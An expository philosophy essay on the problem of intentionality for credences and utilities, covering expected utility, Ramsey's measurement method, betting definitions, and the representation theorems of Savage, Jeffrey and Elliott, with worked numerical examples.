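# The problem of intentionality for degrees of belief and desire

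## What does it mean to believe or want something to a degree?

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that it will rain is about the weather, and a desire that a mosquito go away is about the mosquito. The content of a belief or desire is what someone believes or desires, such as that it will rain. Intentionality has little to do with intentions in the everyday sense. An intention is one kind of mental state, whereas hopes, fears, beliefs and loves all have intentionality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains. The philosopher Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874 and held that it separates minds from everything merely physical.

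Brentano was struck that a mental state can be about something that does not exist. In *Perceiving* (1957), Roderick Chisholm gives the example of the Greek philosopher Diogenes, who could have looked for an honest man even if there had been none, but could not have sat in a tub unless there was one. Looking for something seems to relate a person to a thing, as sitting in something does, yet the thing looked for may not exist.

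Beliefs and desires are so familiar that it takes some effort to see why having them needs explaining. Wolfgang Schwarz's course text on decision theory, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, raises the problem with two questions. If a person is made of particles and nothing else, as many philosophers think, which facts about those particles make it true that the person believes in extraterrestrial life? And what would someone have to build to make an artificial agent with that belief? Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, states the task almost as an algebra exercise: given the facts about a man called Karl as a physical system, solve for his beliefs, desires and meanings.

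Getting the artificial agent to produce the sounds "there is life on other planets" would not be enough to make it believe this, since a loudspeaker can produce the same sounds, and people believe many things they never say. Starting from words also has a deeper problem, because sounds and marks have no meaning apart from the people who use them. Chisholm argues that when we say a German speaker uses "Hund" for dogs, we partly mean that the speaker uses it to express beliefs about dogs. An account of belief that starts from the meanings of words would therefore assume what it is supposed to explain.

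It seems more promising to say that a thought is about horses because horses cause it, but this makes mistakes hard to explain. A cow on a dark night can cause the same thought, and we want to say that the thinker has mistaken a cow for a horse, not that the thought was about horses-or-cows-at-night all along. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* reviews several attempts to separate the right causes from the wrong ones and finds no widely accepted solution.

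### The mushroom

Besides being about something, beliefs and desires vary in strength, which affects what people do. In Schwarz's example, someone finds a mushroom, can't tell whether it is a delicious paddy straw or a poisonous death cap, and has to decide whether she should eat it.

If an agent is hungry but eating might kill her, knowing which outcomes she likes and dislikes is not enough to tell whether she should eat. Death is far worse than hunger, but the labels "good" and "bad" don't capture the difference. Judged by those labels alone, eating looks like the better option, because not eating guarantees something bad while eating offers a chance of something good. So Schwarz gives each outcome a utility, a number that represents how much the agent wants it. Each possible state of the world also has a number, the agent's credence or degree of belief in it, which runs from 0 (certain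 that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true).

| | Paddy straw (credence 0.8) | Death cap (credence 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | satisfied (+1) | dead (−100) |
| Don't eat | hungry (−1) | hungry (−1) |

The credences add up to 1 because she takes these to be the only two possibilities. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might lead to, weighted by her credences. For an act A that leads to outcomes O₁, …, Oₙ in states S₁, …, Sₙ,

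EU(A) = Cr(S₁) · U(O₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ) · U(Oₙ).

For the mushroom this gives

EU(eat) = 0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2

EU(don't eat) = 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−1) = −1.

The name is a little misleading, since she does not expect to get a utility of −19.2. She will get either +1 or −100. According to the standard rule of decision theory, a rational agent picks an act with the greatest expected utility, so she should leave the mushroom alone even though it is probably delicious. With these utilities, eating it has the greater expected utility only if her credence that it is a paddy straw exceeds 99/101, or about 0.98.

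The arithmetic is easy once the numbers are in the table. For an agent like this, the problem of intentionality is to explain what about her makes her credence 0.8 rather than 0.6, or makes her want to avoid death so much more than hunger.

### Kind, content and strength

An answer to the problem of intentionality has to determine three things about each of a person's attitudes: whether it is a belief or a desire, what its content is, and how strong it is. Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by whether the attitude has to fit the world or the world has to fit the attitude. A belief is true if the world already is as the believer takes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants it. The two kinds of attitude can have the same content, as do the belief that a mushroom is a paddy straw and the desire that it be one. Strength matters when desires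 conflict. If someone wants both to lose weight and to eat ice cream, we predict what she will do when the ice cream arrives by asking which she wants more.

Most philosophers who write about credence hold that its strength belongs to the attitude rather than to its content. On this view, a credence of 0.5 in rain has the content that it will rain, and is different from a belief that the probability of rain is 0.5. Edward Elliott (2019) gives an example in *Betting against the Zen Monk*. Elliott is confident of never becoming a karaoke world champion, and this attitude is about Elliott's limited singing ability, with no probability in its content.

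Michael Titelbaum, in *Precise Credences*, gives reasons for distinguishing degrees of belief from beliefs about probability. Children seem to be more or less confident of things before they have any concept of probability. It is hard to find one concept of probability that applies to everything a person might have a degree of belief in. And a person can be more or less confident that the probability of rain is 0.5, so putting the degree into the content of a belief does not remove degrees from the attitude.

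A credence can differ from a belief about objective probability. Suppose a fair coin is tossed out of sight to decide whether the next toss will use a coin with two heads or a coin with two tails. A person who knows all this knows that the objective probability of heads on the next toss is now either 0 or 1. She therefore doesn't believe that it is 0.5, but 0.5 is still the sensible credence for her to have.

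The coin example comes from Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), who defend the minority view. In *Belief about Probability*, they reply that there is another sort of probability, evidential probability, which is how well a body of evidence supports a claim. In the coin case the evidential probability of heads is 0.5, and on their view a credence is a full belief about probability in this sense. This handles the coin case, but it also means that a toddler who is fairly sure the dog is outside has a belief with a probability in its content, which is awkward given Titelbaum's point about children. If Buchanan and Dogramaci were right, explaining strengths would become part of explaining contents, and we would still have to say what makes a physical state a belief about evidential probability.

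If strength does belong to the attitude, it is a psychological quantity, and Elliott asks two things about it:

- **Characterisation:** under what conditions does an agent have a belief with a given content and a given strength?
- **Justification:** what entitles us to measure these strengths with the numbers we use?

Justifying the use of numbers for degrees of belief means explaining why they are a suitable way to represent how strong beliefs are, not how to find out which numbers are correct. Similarly, we can ask why the Celsius scale is a suitable way to represent temperatures without asking how a thermometer works. When we say that one belief is much stronger than another, or perhaps twice as strong, something about the beliefs has to make the comparison meaningful.

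Elliott thinks the two questions are connected. A theory might say that a person believes something to degree 0.5 when she meets one condition and to degree 0.6 when she meets another, without anything in how the conditions are related explaining why the second belief is stronger. Such a theory is possible, but it would be very odd. So a good account of the conditions should also justify the numbers. A justification of the numbers need not fully explain what it is to have a belief, because there may be more to having a belief than whatever makes its strength measurable. The same two questions arise for utility. We need to know what makes it true that the mushroom finder dreads death more than hunger, and also what we learn from −100 that we would not learn from −50, given that she would refuse the mushroom either way.

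### Why behaviour alone does not settle it

If we look for the conditions in what people do, we find that a belief or desire leads to a particular action only in combination with other attitudes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* discusses a stock example, noting that someone who believes that it is raining takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry, remembers where the umbrella is and thinks it will keep the rain off. A person who believes that it is raining but enjoys a soaking leaves the umbrella at home, as does a person who hates getting wet but believes that the sky is clear. Similarly, a desire to stay dry leads someone to carry an umbrella only if she thinks it is raining or might rain.

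In the first half of the twentieth century, logical behaviourists such as Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel hoped to translate all talk about minds into talk about behaviour. Philosophers now generally agree that the project failed for this reason.

Chisholm shows how attempts to define an expectation without mentioning other mental states fail. Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. Suppose we define this expectation as follows: Jones is in a bodily state that meeting his aunt there would fulfil, or that failing to meet her would disrupt. But Jones might meet her and take her for someone else, and then the state would not be fulfilled. We could add that he must recognise her. Then he might meet her at the station while believing that he is at the bus terminal, and be surprised to see her. We could add a condition about where he believes he is. Even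 so, he may not care about his aunt, or may have more pressing things to do than look for her. Each condition we add mentions a belief or a desire, the kinds of state we wanted to define. Chisholm allows that some simple expectations in infants and animals might be exceptions.

Chisholm also considers a definition from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite. Roughly, to believe something is to act in a way that will tend to satisfy one's wishes if the belief is true, but not if it is false. Chisholm's counterexample is people who went over Niagara Falls. They correctly believed that the water at the bottom is deep, and they wished to survive, but going over the falls did not tend to satisfy that wish. Presumably they were wrong about something else, since whether a true belief leads to successful action also depends on the person's other beliefs.

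Degrees make the trouble easy to see, because we can put numbers on it. Keep the utilities of a good meal (+1) and of hunger (−1) as they were, and vary the mushroom finder's credence in the paddy straw and her utility for death:

| Credence in paddy straw | Utility of death | Expected utility of eating | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −100 | −19.2 | leaves it |
| 0.99 | −1000 | −9.01 | leaves it |
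| 0.8 | −5 | −0.2 | eats it |
| 0 | +10 | +10 | eats it |

An onlooker who sees her walk away can't tell whether she seriously doubts that the mushroom is safe or has hardly any doubt but an enormous fear of dying. If she eats it, she may be fairly confident that it is safe, or she may be certain that it is deadly and want to die. Almost any belief can fit almost any behaviour if we attribute suitable desires, and the same is true of desires if we attribute suitable beliefs. A single choice rules out some combinations of credence and utility but leaves many others possible.

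So nobody can define either belief or desire by behaviour while leaving the other open. But something might still fix the two together.

### Mass, force and the everyday words

Physics offers a precedent for defining two quantities together. Schwarz claims that Newton never defines mass or force. Newton instead states laws of motion that describe how they behave. For example, an object accelerates at a rate equal to the force on it divided by its mass. These laws define both notions implicitly: mass is whatever plays the mass role in them, and force is whatever plays the force role. The comparison holds even if Schwarz's description of Newton's text is not quite accurate.

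Just as a single refusal of the mushroom doesn't reveal a credence and a utility, a single acceleration doesn't reveal the force and mass behind it, since doubling both leaves the acceleration unchanged. But a body keeps its mass from one push to the next, so each further observation has to fit the same value. Perhaps credences and utilities are like this, and we should understand them through their joint role in producing action. The parallel is imperfect, though, because Schwarz presents the theory of credence and utility as an idealised model that leaves out most of what makes human behaviour interesting, and a rule that people follow only roughly constrains the quantities in it less tightly than an exact law would.

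If the theory gives the terms their meaning, we have no reason to expect them to match the everyday words "belief" and "desire" perfectly. In one ordinary sense, Schwarz acts against desire by refusing a fourth slice of cake, knowing it would cause nausea. Utility, however, covers everything that moves the agent, so a single number reflects the craving, the dread of nausea and any moral principle about leaving cake for others. Utility does not mean self-interest either, although economists often use the word that way.

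"Belief" fits no better. Titelbaum is more confident than not that he will go in to the office tomorrow, but would not say "I believe I will". Defining everyday belief as credence above some threshold, say 0.95, can also make a sensible person's beliefs inconsistent. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, she has credence 0.99 that ticket 1 will lose, and the same for every other ticket. These credences are reasonable, but by the definition she believes of each ticket that it will lose, while also believing that one of them will win, and these beliefs cannot all be true. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the same problem arises in a bigger lottery.

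Keith Frankish points out in *Partial Belief and Flat-out Belief* that we also talk about desire in both ways, sometimes saying that we want one thing more than another and sometimes simply that we want something. Schwarz's terms refer to the graded states, and they apply to many animals too, whether or not genuine belief requires a language.

One proposal is that to have certain credences and utilities is to be disposed to act in ways that make sense in light of them. Lewis worked out a version of this. If this proposal is right, the theory of what the mushroom finder should do also helps explain what her beliefs and desires are.

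## Can strengths of belief and desire be measured from choices?

Refusing a mushroom once is consistent with many combinations of credence and utility, but a long series of choices is consistent with far fewer. In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926 and published posthumously in 1931, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey described a series of choices that would in principle determine both.

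Before he could measure strength of belief, Ramsey had to say what it was. He rejected the natural suggestion that it is the intensity of a feeling of conviction. He thought it would be hard to put numbers on such feelings, but his main objection was that the suggestion is plainly false. In a passage that Richard Bradley quotes in *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem*, Ramsey points out that "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". For example, people are as sure that the floor will hold them as they are of anything, but they feel nothing about it. Schwarz adds, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, that if credence were a feeling, it would be hard to see why it should guide choices in the way decision theory requires, or why it should respond to evidence.

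Ramsey instead described the degree of a belief, roughly, as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, reads this as an early form of functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever state plays a certain role in causing behaviour and other states.

Ramsey imagines a traveller at a crossroads who thinks, without being certain, that one of the roads is the right one, and who sees someone across the fields who could tell him. How far he will go out of his way to ask depends on how sure he is. Suppose that taking the wrong road would lower his utility by 10 units, and that he is only just willing to ask when the walk would lower it by 2. His expected loss from not asking must then be 2, so his credence that he has the wrong road must be 0.2, and his credence that he has the right one 0.8. But an onlooker can work this out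 only if she already knows his utilities.

### Credence as a betting price

The easiest way to avoid this problem is to use money in place of utility. A unit bet on rain is a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. For someone whose credence in rain is 0.7, the average payoff, weighted by credence, is 0.7 × £1 + 0.3 × £0, or 70p. In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who had reached similar ideas independently of Ramsey, reversed this calculation to define credence. On his definition, a person's credence in rain is the price, as a fraction of the stake, at which she would either buy or sell the ticket. Schwarz compares this to weighing a lump of iron on a balance, with the £1 stake in place of the standard kilogram.

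The definition also seemed to explain why credences should obey the rules of probability. In Schwarz's example, someone has credence 0.4 in one proposition, 0.2 in another that is incompatible with it, and only 0.5 that one or the other is true. By the definition, she will buy unit bets on the two propositions for 40p and 20p, and sell for 50p a unit bet that one or the other is true. Together, the bets she bought pay out the same amount as the bet she sold, so she loses 10p whatever happens. Bettors call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

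Defining degrees of belief by betting behavior has obvious counterexamples, though. The owner of a football team may back it at absurd odds out of loyalty, while judging its chances realistically. A puritan who thinks gambling is a sin won't buy or sell a bet on rain at any price, even if she is nearly certain that it will rain.

Making a bet can also affect whether the proposition bet on is true. Schwarz is confident that he will buy no bets today. By the definition, a unit bet on that proposition should be worth nearly £1 to him, but buying it would make the proposition false, so he would be foolish to pay even 10p. The offer of a bet can also change your beliefs, since a stranger who is keen to bet on tails gives you a reason to doubt that the coin is fair. In *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, Lina Eriksson and Wlodek Rabinowicz find that in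 such cases, how likely someone thinks A is can differ from how likely she thinks A would be if she bet on it. The second is what matters to a bettor. Ramsey had already objected to measuring belief by ordinary bets because the offer of a bet might alter the person's opinion, because people enjoy or dislike the excitement of betting, and because money matters less to those who have more of it.

It is also odd to define a quantity by the device that measures it. If temperature were defined as whatever a mercury thermometer reads, a faulty thermometer could never be wrong, and the centre of the sun, where no thermometer would survive, would have no temperature. Richard Jeffrey, an American philosopher who developed Ramsey's approach, treated bets as a way of measuring credence, not as a definition of it. If he is right, bets just don't work as a measure for the puritan and the team owner, and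 we can look for a better one.

But then we have to explain what the instrument measures. Commentators disagree about how far Ramsey saw this. Elliott reads the essay as sympathetic to the idea that "degree of belief" has no precise meaning until someone specifies how to measure it. Bradley holds that Ramsey was not an operationalist (someone who defines a quantity by the procedure for measuring it), because he recognised that specifying a procedure for measuring belief requires already having a fairly rich idea of what belief is like.

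### When a dollar is not a unit of utility

Of all the assumptions behind de Finetti's definition, the one about money is the easiest to put right, and an example shows how it fails. Suppose that for some agent the utility of having x dollars is √x, so that $100 has utility 10 and $400 has utility 20. She starts with nothing, her credence in rain is 0.5, and someone hands her a ticket that pays $400 if it rains. Its expected utility is

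0.5 × √400 + 0.5 × √0 = 10,

which is the same as the utility of $100 for certain. She would therefore swap the ticket for $100. Dividing the price by the stake, as the definition tells us to, gives 100/400 = 0.25, which is half her real credence. A ticket that pays $400 if it stays dry would also be worth $100 to her, so by the definition she is 25% confident that it will rain and 25% confident that it won't.

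A common reply is to keep the stakes small compared with what the person owns, and this does help. If she already has $10,000, and the utility of her total wealth is its square root, the same ticket is worth about $199 to her and the quotient is about 0.498. But small stakes can matter a lot. Schwarz imagines someone who has £1.50, needs £1.70 for the bus, and will otherwise have to walk for fifty minutes in the rain. A stranger offers to take the £1.50 and toss a fair coin, paying £1.70 for heads and nothing for tails. It makes sense to accept, but by the definition, accepting would show a credence of at least 0.88 that the coin will land heads.

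### Ramsey's method

Ramsey's solution was to find the utilities first, using gambles in which credence makes no difference, and then use the utilities to find the credences. A gamble here is any arrangement that gives the agent one outcome if some proposition is true and another if it is false.

The method starts with a proposition N that the agent believes to degree ½, which an onlooker has to find from her preferences alone. Offer her "$400 if N, nothing otherwise" and "nothing if N, $400 otherwise". If she thinks N more likely than not she will prefer the first, and if she thinks it less likely she will prefer the second. Suppose she is indifferent, although she would rather have $400 than nothing. Then

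Cr(N) · U($400) + (1 − Cr(N)) · U($0) = Cr(N) · U($0) + (1 − Cr(N)) · U($400),

and since the two utilities differ, Cr(N) has to be ½.

This reasoning goes wrong if she cares about N. Suppose N is the proposition that it will rain, and the outcomes are a picnic and a trip to a museum. A picnic is worth 10 to her in dry weather and 0 in the rain, while the museum is worth 4 in any weather. Her credence in rain is ½. "Picnic if it rains, museum if not" has expected utility 2, and "museum if it rains, picnic if not" has expected utility 7, so she prefers the second. An onlooker who ignored the effect of rain on picnics would conclude that she expects a dry day. Ramsey therefore required N to be what he called "ethically neutral", meaning that the agent doesn't mind whether N is true, whatever else she gets. An example might be the proposition that the number of stars is even.

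With N in hand, the onlooker can compare differences in utility. Take four outcomes A, B, C and D, and suppose the agent is indifferent between "A if N, D otherwise" and "B if N, C otherwise". Each outcome has the same weight of ½, so the weights drop out and leave

U(A) + U(D) = U(B) + U(C), which means that U(A) − U(B) = U(C) − U(D).

So she prefers A to B by exactly as much as she prefers C to D, which we could not have learned just by asking her to rank the four outcomes.

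The onlooker next builds a utility scale. She doesn't know about the square roots, so she picks two outcomes and gives them numbers, say 0 for nothing and 1 for $400, much as the Celsius scale gives 0 and 100 to the freezing and boiling points of water. She then looks for a sum that the agent values exactly as much as "$400 if N, nothing otherwise". That sum is $100, which therefore has utility 0.5. Repeating this between nothing and $100 gives $25, with utility 0.25, and between $100 and $400 it gives $225, with utility 0.75. She can also extend the scale upwards. The agent is indifferent between "$900 if N, nothing otherwise" and "$400 if N, $100 otherwise", so $900 must have utility 1.5.

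| Outcome | $0 | $25 | $100 | $225 | $400 | $900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |

These are the square roots divided by 20, found entirely from her preferences.

Finally, the onlooker can measure the agent's credence in any proposition p by finding a sure outcome that she values exactly as much as a bet on p. That gives the utility of the bet, which must equal Cr(p) · U(win) + (1 − Cr(p)) · U(lose). Rearranging gives Ramsey's formula:

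credence in p = (U(bet) − U(lose)) / (U(win) − U(lose)).

The agent valued the $400 ticket on rain at $100, which has utility 0.5 on the new scale. Her credence in rain is therefore (0.5 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0.5, which is correct. If she had valued the ticket at $225, her credence would have been 0.75. De Finetti's quotient has the same form but wrongly uses dollars instead of utilities.

The proposition p needn't be neutral if we describe the outcomes fully. If she minds getting wet, winning is "$400 and a wet day" and losing is "nothing and a dry day". The formula assumes that her credences in p and in its falsity add up to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* points out, so it can't reveal that they don't.

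### Is this circular?

We can work out someone's utilities from her choices by assuming that she maximises expected utility. This may seem circular, since we need her utilities to know whether she does. Schwarz answers in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that we are applying the rule backwards, from choices to attitudes, and that measuring anything hidden requires some assumption about how it affects what we can see. The assumption can also fail, because some patterns of preference don't fit any utilities.

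Ramsey knew that the psychology he relied on was doubtful. He said the theory that people do what they think most likely to get them what they want was "now universally discarded", but he thought it near enough to the truth for deliberate choices, and compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which is false but useful. By 1929 he had drawn back further, and in *Probability and Partial Belief* he replaced the psychological reading of his essay with one on which the numbers express a condition of consistency on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

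The method also answers an objection from economists. Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" argued that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences. Someone who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk might have utilities of 3, 2 and 1 or, equally well, 100, 0 and −8. If choices revealed only an order, expected utilities would be meaningless, since the act with the highest expected utility would often depend on which numbers we picked. Ramsey's gambles show that preferences can reveal more. Once we assign numbers to two outcomes, the agent's preferences fix all the others. Utility is then like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where the zero and the size of a degree are conventional but the ratio of one rise in temperature to another is the same on both scales. Ramsey's formula divides one difference in utility by another, so it gives the same credence on every such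 scale.

This explains how giving the mushroom finder a utility of −100 for death differs from giving her −50. The number means nothing on its own, but if a good meal is +1 and hunger is −1, then with −100 she would eat the mushroom only if her credence that it is safe were above about 0.98. With −50, the threshold would be 49/51, or about 0.96. If her credence were 0.97, she would refuse the mushroom with the first utility and eat it with the second.

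In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern rediscovered the main idea in a simpler form, using lotteries with known objective probabilities in place of gambles on N. Economists mostly learned the subject from them. Their method works only if the agent's credences match the known probabilities, so it measures only her utilities.

### What a representation theorem proves

Ramsey's procedure works only on people whose preferences fit together. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea, no utilities will fit. A representation theorem lists conditions on preferences and proves two things about any agent who meets them:

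- **Existence:** there are credences that obey the rules of probability, and utilities, such that she prefers one option to another exactly when it has the greater expected utility.
- **Uniqueness:** no other such credences would do, and the only other utilities that would do are the same ones with a different zero and unit.

Existence without uniqueness is cheap, since even the mushroom finder's one refusal fits some credence and utility.

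The uniqueness is also limited, since it holds only relative to a decision rule and to assumptions about what kind of numbers go into that rule, as Elliott (2017) stresses in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds out Prediction*. A theorem may show that only one set of probabilities fits the agent's preferences when combined with utilities in the usual way, but other numbers combined in another way could also fit them. And the fact that we can represent someone as having a credence of 0.8 doesn't imply that she has one.

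Ramsey listed eight conditions and stated, without proof, that they were enough. Some look like demands on any sensible person, for example that someone who is indifferent between A and B and between B and C is also indifferent between A and C. Others only ensure that there is enough to choose between. The person must believe some neutral proposition to degree ½, and for any two outcomes there must be a third exactly halfway between them in value, which requires infinitely many outcomes. Schwarz says that these can hardly be requirements of rationality. If we only want to measure credence, such conditions are a nuisance, like having too few weights for a balance. They are much worse in a definition, because someone for whom nothing was exactly halfway between tea and coffee would then have no credences at all.

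### Savage's acts and Jeffrey's propositions

The American statistician Leonard Savage proved the best-known theorem of this kind in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage's agent has preferences between acts. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, like a row of the mushroom table.

Unlike Ramsey, Savage measures credences before utilities. If someone would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if a certain horse wins, she thinks rain is more likely, provided that she would have the same preference for any other prize worth having. To assign numbers to her credences, we can compare rain with the results of coin tosses. Suppose she regards the eight possible results of three tosses as equally likely. If she would rather bet on rain than on any five of these results, but would rather bet on any six of them than on rain, her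 credence in rain is between 5/8 and 6/8. More tosses narrow this range, and one of Savage's conditions guarantees that the possibilities can always be divided finely enough. Once we know her credences, we can use gambles on these events to measure her utilities.

This avoids Ramsey's neutral proposition, but only because Savage makes the stronger assumption that the value of an outcome never depends on the state in which it occurs. In Elliott's example, a swim in the sea would have to be equally attractive in warm weather, in cold weather and after reports of sharks. Savage also needs acts that lead to the same outcome in every state. One such act would lead to the mushroom finder dying of mushroom poisoning even in the state where the mushroom is harmless, and nobody could perform it.

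Savage's theorem is also limited because it gives credences only for events, which are sets of states. The states leave open what the agent does and anything that depends on it. Elliott is highly confident that he will eat dinner tomorrow, but whether he does depends partly on him, so the theorem assigns no credence to it. Some philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn, welcome part of this result because they think it absurd to have credences about an act that is entirely under one's control. Elliott disagrees, but even if they are right, the theorem also leaves out credences about things that are only partly under the agent's control, such as whether he eats dinner.

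Jeffrey's theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), for which Ethan Bolker supplied the mathematics, drops the division into acts, states and outcomes. The agent instead has preferences between propositions. To prefer one proposition to another is, roughly, to think that the first would be better news. A proposition's value is the average value of the ways it might be true, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition is true. Suppose a parcel has arrived, and the news that it contains a book is worth 1 to someone, while the news that it contains socks is worth 0. If the news that it contains one or the other (and not both) is worth 0.75, she must think the book three times as likely as the socks, because (3 × 1 + 1 × 0)/4 = 0.75.

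Preferences between ordinary pieces of news therefore carry information about credence, without the need for strange gambles. We can also test for equal credence without a scale. The test uses two incompatible propositions that the agent values equally and a third, incompatible with both, that she values differently. If she is indifferent between "the first or the third" and "the second or the third", she thinks the first two equally likely.

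Jeffrey's framework has a weaker uniqueness result than Ramsey's because it has no counterpart to Ramsey's N, which fixes the utility scale independently of the other credences. We can therefore often change the credences and compensate by changing the utilities. Two sets of numbers that fit the same preferences can even differ on which of two propositions the agent thinks more likely. Bradley shows in *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* that the credences are unique again if the agent also has preferences between conditionals, such as "if it rains, the picnic is off". Such conditionals closely resemble Ramsey's gambles.

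| | Preferences between | What there has to be | What the preferences fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey | outcomes and two-outcome gambles | a neutral proposition believed to degree ½; an outcome halfway between any two | credences; utilities except for zero and unit |
| Savage | acts that assign outcomes to states | acts with the same outcome in every state; finely divisible states | credences in events; utilities except for zero and unit |
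| Jeffrey and Bolker | propositions | ever finer divisions of propositions | credences and utilities only up to changes that offset one another |

### Doing without ethical neutrality

Ramsey's theorem determines strengths of belief and desire more precisely than Jeffrey's, and it doesn't require a swim to have the same value whether or not there are sharks. But the whole theorem depends on at least one proposition being ethically neutral, and such propositions are surprisingly hard to find.

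Ramsey's own definition of neutrality depended on logical atomism, Ludwig Wittgenstein's theory that every possible world is built from simple facts that can vary independently. A proposition about one of these facts is neutral if the agent is always indifferent between two worlds that differ only in that fact. Few philosophers now believe in such facts. Without them, we might call a proposition P neutral if adding P or its negation to any other proposition makes no difference to how much the agent wants it. But even the result of a coin toss isn't neutral on this definition. Elliott considers the proposition that either the coin lands heads and I get $100,000, or it doesn't and I get kicked in the shins. Adding "heads" to that means I get the money, and adding "not heads" means I get the kick. We can construct a similar example for any proposition that could be either true or false, so no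 such proposition is even close to neutral on this definition.

We can block the trick by requiring indifference only when we add P to one of the highly specific outcomes in Ramsey's gambles, since the either-or proposition isn't one of those. That removes a reason to think that there are no neutral propositions, but it gives us no reason to think that every agent has one.

Elliott's way out is to change the test for credence ½ so that neutrality doesn't matter. Ramsey swaps the same two outcomes between the two sides of a gamble. He can't take complete possible worlds as his outcomes, because a world in which it rains is not something anyone can get if it stays dry. Elliott notices that the outcomes needn't be the same, as long as they are equally good. Go back to the woman who likes picnics, and add two more outcomes, a concert on a wet day, which is worth 10 to her, and a short walk on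 a dry day, which is worth 4. Now offer her these gambles:

| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | concert (10) | walk (4) |
| Second gamble | museum (4) | picnic (10) |

If z is her credence in rain, she is indifferent only if 10z + 4(1 − z) = 4z + 10(1 − z), which holds only if z is ½. So rain can serve as the even-chance proposition even though she cares a great deal about the weather. We can use the same device to compare differences in utility, and the rest of Ramsey's construction still works.

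Instead of a neutral proposition, Elliott needs to assume that for any two worlds there is some proposition, believed to degree ½, that is true in a world as good as the first and false in a world as good as the second. This assumption seems much easier to satisfy. For example, someone far away tossed a coin long ago, and nobody noticed how it landed. For almost any world with such a toss, there is another just as good in which the coin landed the other way. Elliott admits that a few worlds may have no equal in value, and expects that the theorem would then leave some credences and utilities undetermined.

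The resulting credences needn't obey the rules of probability. The theorem does require that the measured credence in a proposition not depend on the prizes. If the agent values a bet on rain at three quarters of the way from losing to winning for one pair of prizes, the same must hold for every other pair. But the agent can still be more confident of something specific than of something more general that it entails. Elliott counts this as an advantage, since ordinary people's credences probably aren't coherent. The theorem also covers only gambles with two outcomes, so an agent can meet all of its conditions and still make complicated decisions badly.

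### From preferences back to choices

All these theorems start from preferences, most of which nobody will ever reveal by choosing. Ramsey imagined asking someone to choose between worlds after convincing her that we had "the power of the Almighty" and could give her whichever one she picked. Jeffrey objected that convincing her of this would drastically change the beliefs we were trying to measure. This is a larger version of the problem with bets that change what they are about. In Schwarz's example, someone wants peace in Syria and also wants to be able to play the piano. If we could offer her a choice between peace in Syria and a gamble with the two as prizes, she could work out from the offer alone that she would get one or the other.

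A person's real choices don't show for certain what she prefers either. Someone who takes an apple instead of a banana may have been indifferent and picked at random, or may have thought the banana was wax.

According to Elliott, Bradley suggests asking people to choose as if the options were available, without trying to convince them that they are. To the extent that people can do this, it doesn't change their credences. It would also help with the puritan, who can consider which of two arrangements she would rather have without gambling. But we then learn how she ranks the options by her present beliefs and desires, which Schwarz argues we have to distinguish from a disposition to choose. At best, the theorems derive credences and utilities from the ranking.

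This matters for the problem of intentionality because a preference is itself a mental state that is about something. Elliott (2015), in *Representation Theorems and the Grounds of Intentionality*, defends the idea that preferences can explain much of what it is to have credences and utilities, but concludes that no existing theorem explains them in wholly non-mental terms. Dispositions to behave would be a better starting point for a non-mental explanation. But to infer someone's preferences from how she would behave, we need to know what she would take herself to be choosing between, and that is a fact about her beliefs.

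## Do preferences settle how strong a belief is?

Representation theorems single out one set of credences only if we hold fixed the rule of choice and the kind of utility. If we relax either, very different credences can fit the same preferences.

### Trading credence for utility

The mushroom finder had credence 0.2 that she was holding a death cap. Halve that to 0.1 and double both utilities in the death cap column:

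| | Paddy straw (0.8) | Death cap (0.1) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | +1 | −200 | −19.2 |
| Don't eat | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The two sums are the same as before. The new credences add up to only 0.9, but we can make them add up to 1 by dividing both by 0.9, which gives 8/9 and 1/9. This also divides the two sums by 0.9, to about −21.3 and −1.1, so leaving the mushroom is still the better act.

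*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives the general method. To change someone's credence in a state from p to q, we multiply every utility in that state by p/q. The only restriction is that q can't be zero where p isn't. We can even swap the mushroom finder's credences, so that she is 80% confident that the mushroom is deadly. The utilities for the paddy straw then become +4 and −4, those for the death cap become −25 and −0.25, and the expected utilities are still −19.2 and −1. On this description, she thinks the mushroom is probably deadly but minds dying much less than she did on the original one.

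When a single refusal left her credence open, looking at more of her choices helped, but it doesn't help here. An act's expected utility is a sum of products, each a credence times a utility, and the recipe leaves every product unchanged. So every act keeps the same expected utility, including acts that nobody will ever offer her.

The recipe drops Savage's assumption of state-independence, that an outcome has the same utility in every state. In the original table, hunger was worth −1 whatever the mushroom was, but now it is twice as bad if the mushroom is a death cap. Ramsey's method needs a similar assumption. Someone who is indifferent between getting $400 if N is true and getting it if N is false might have credence ⅓ in N and care twice as much about money if N is true. Ramsey rules this out only by requiring N to be ethically neutral.

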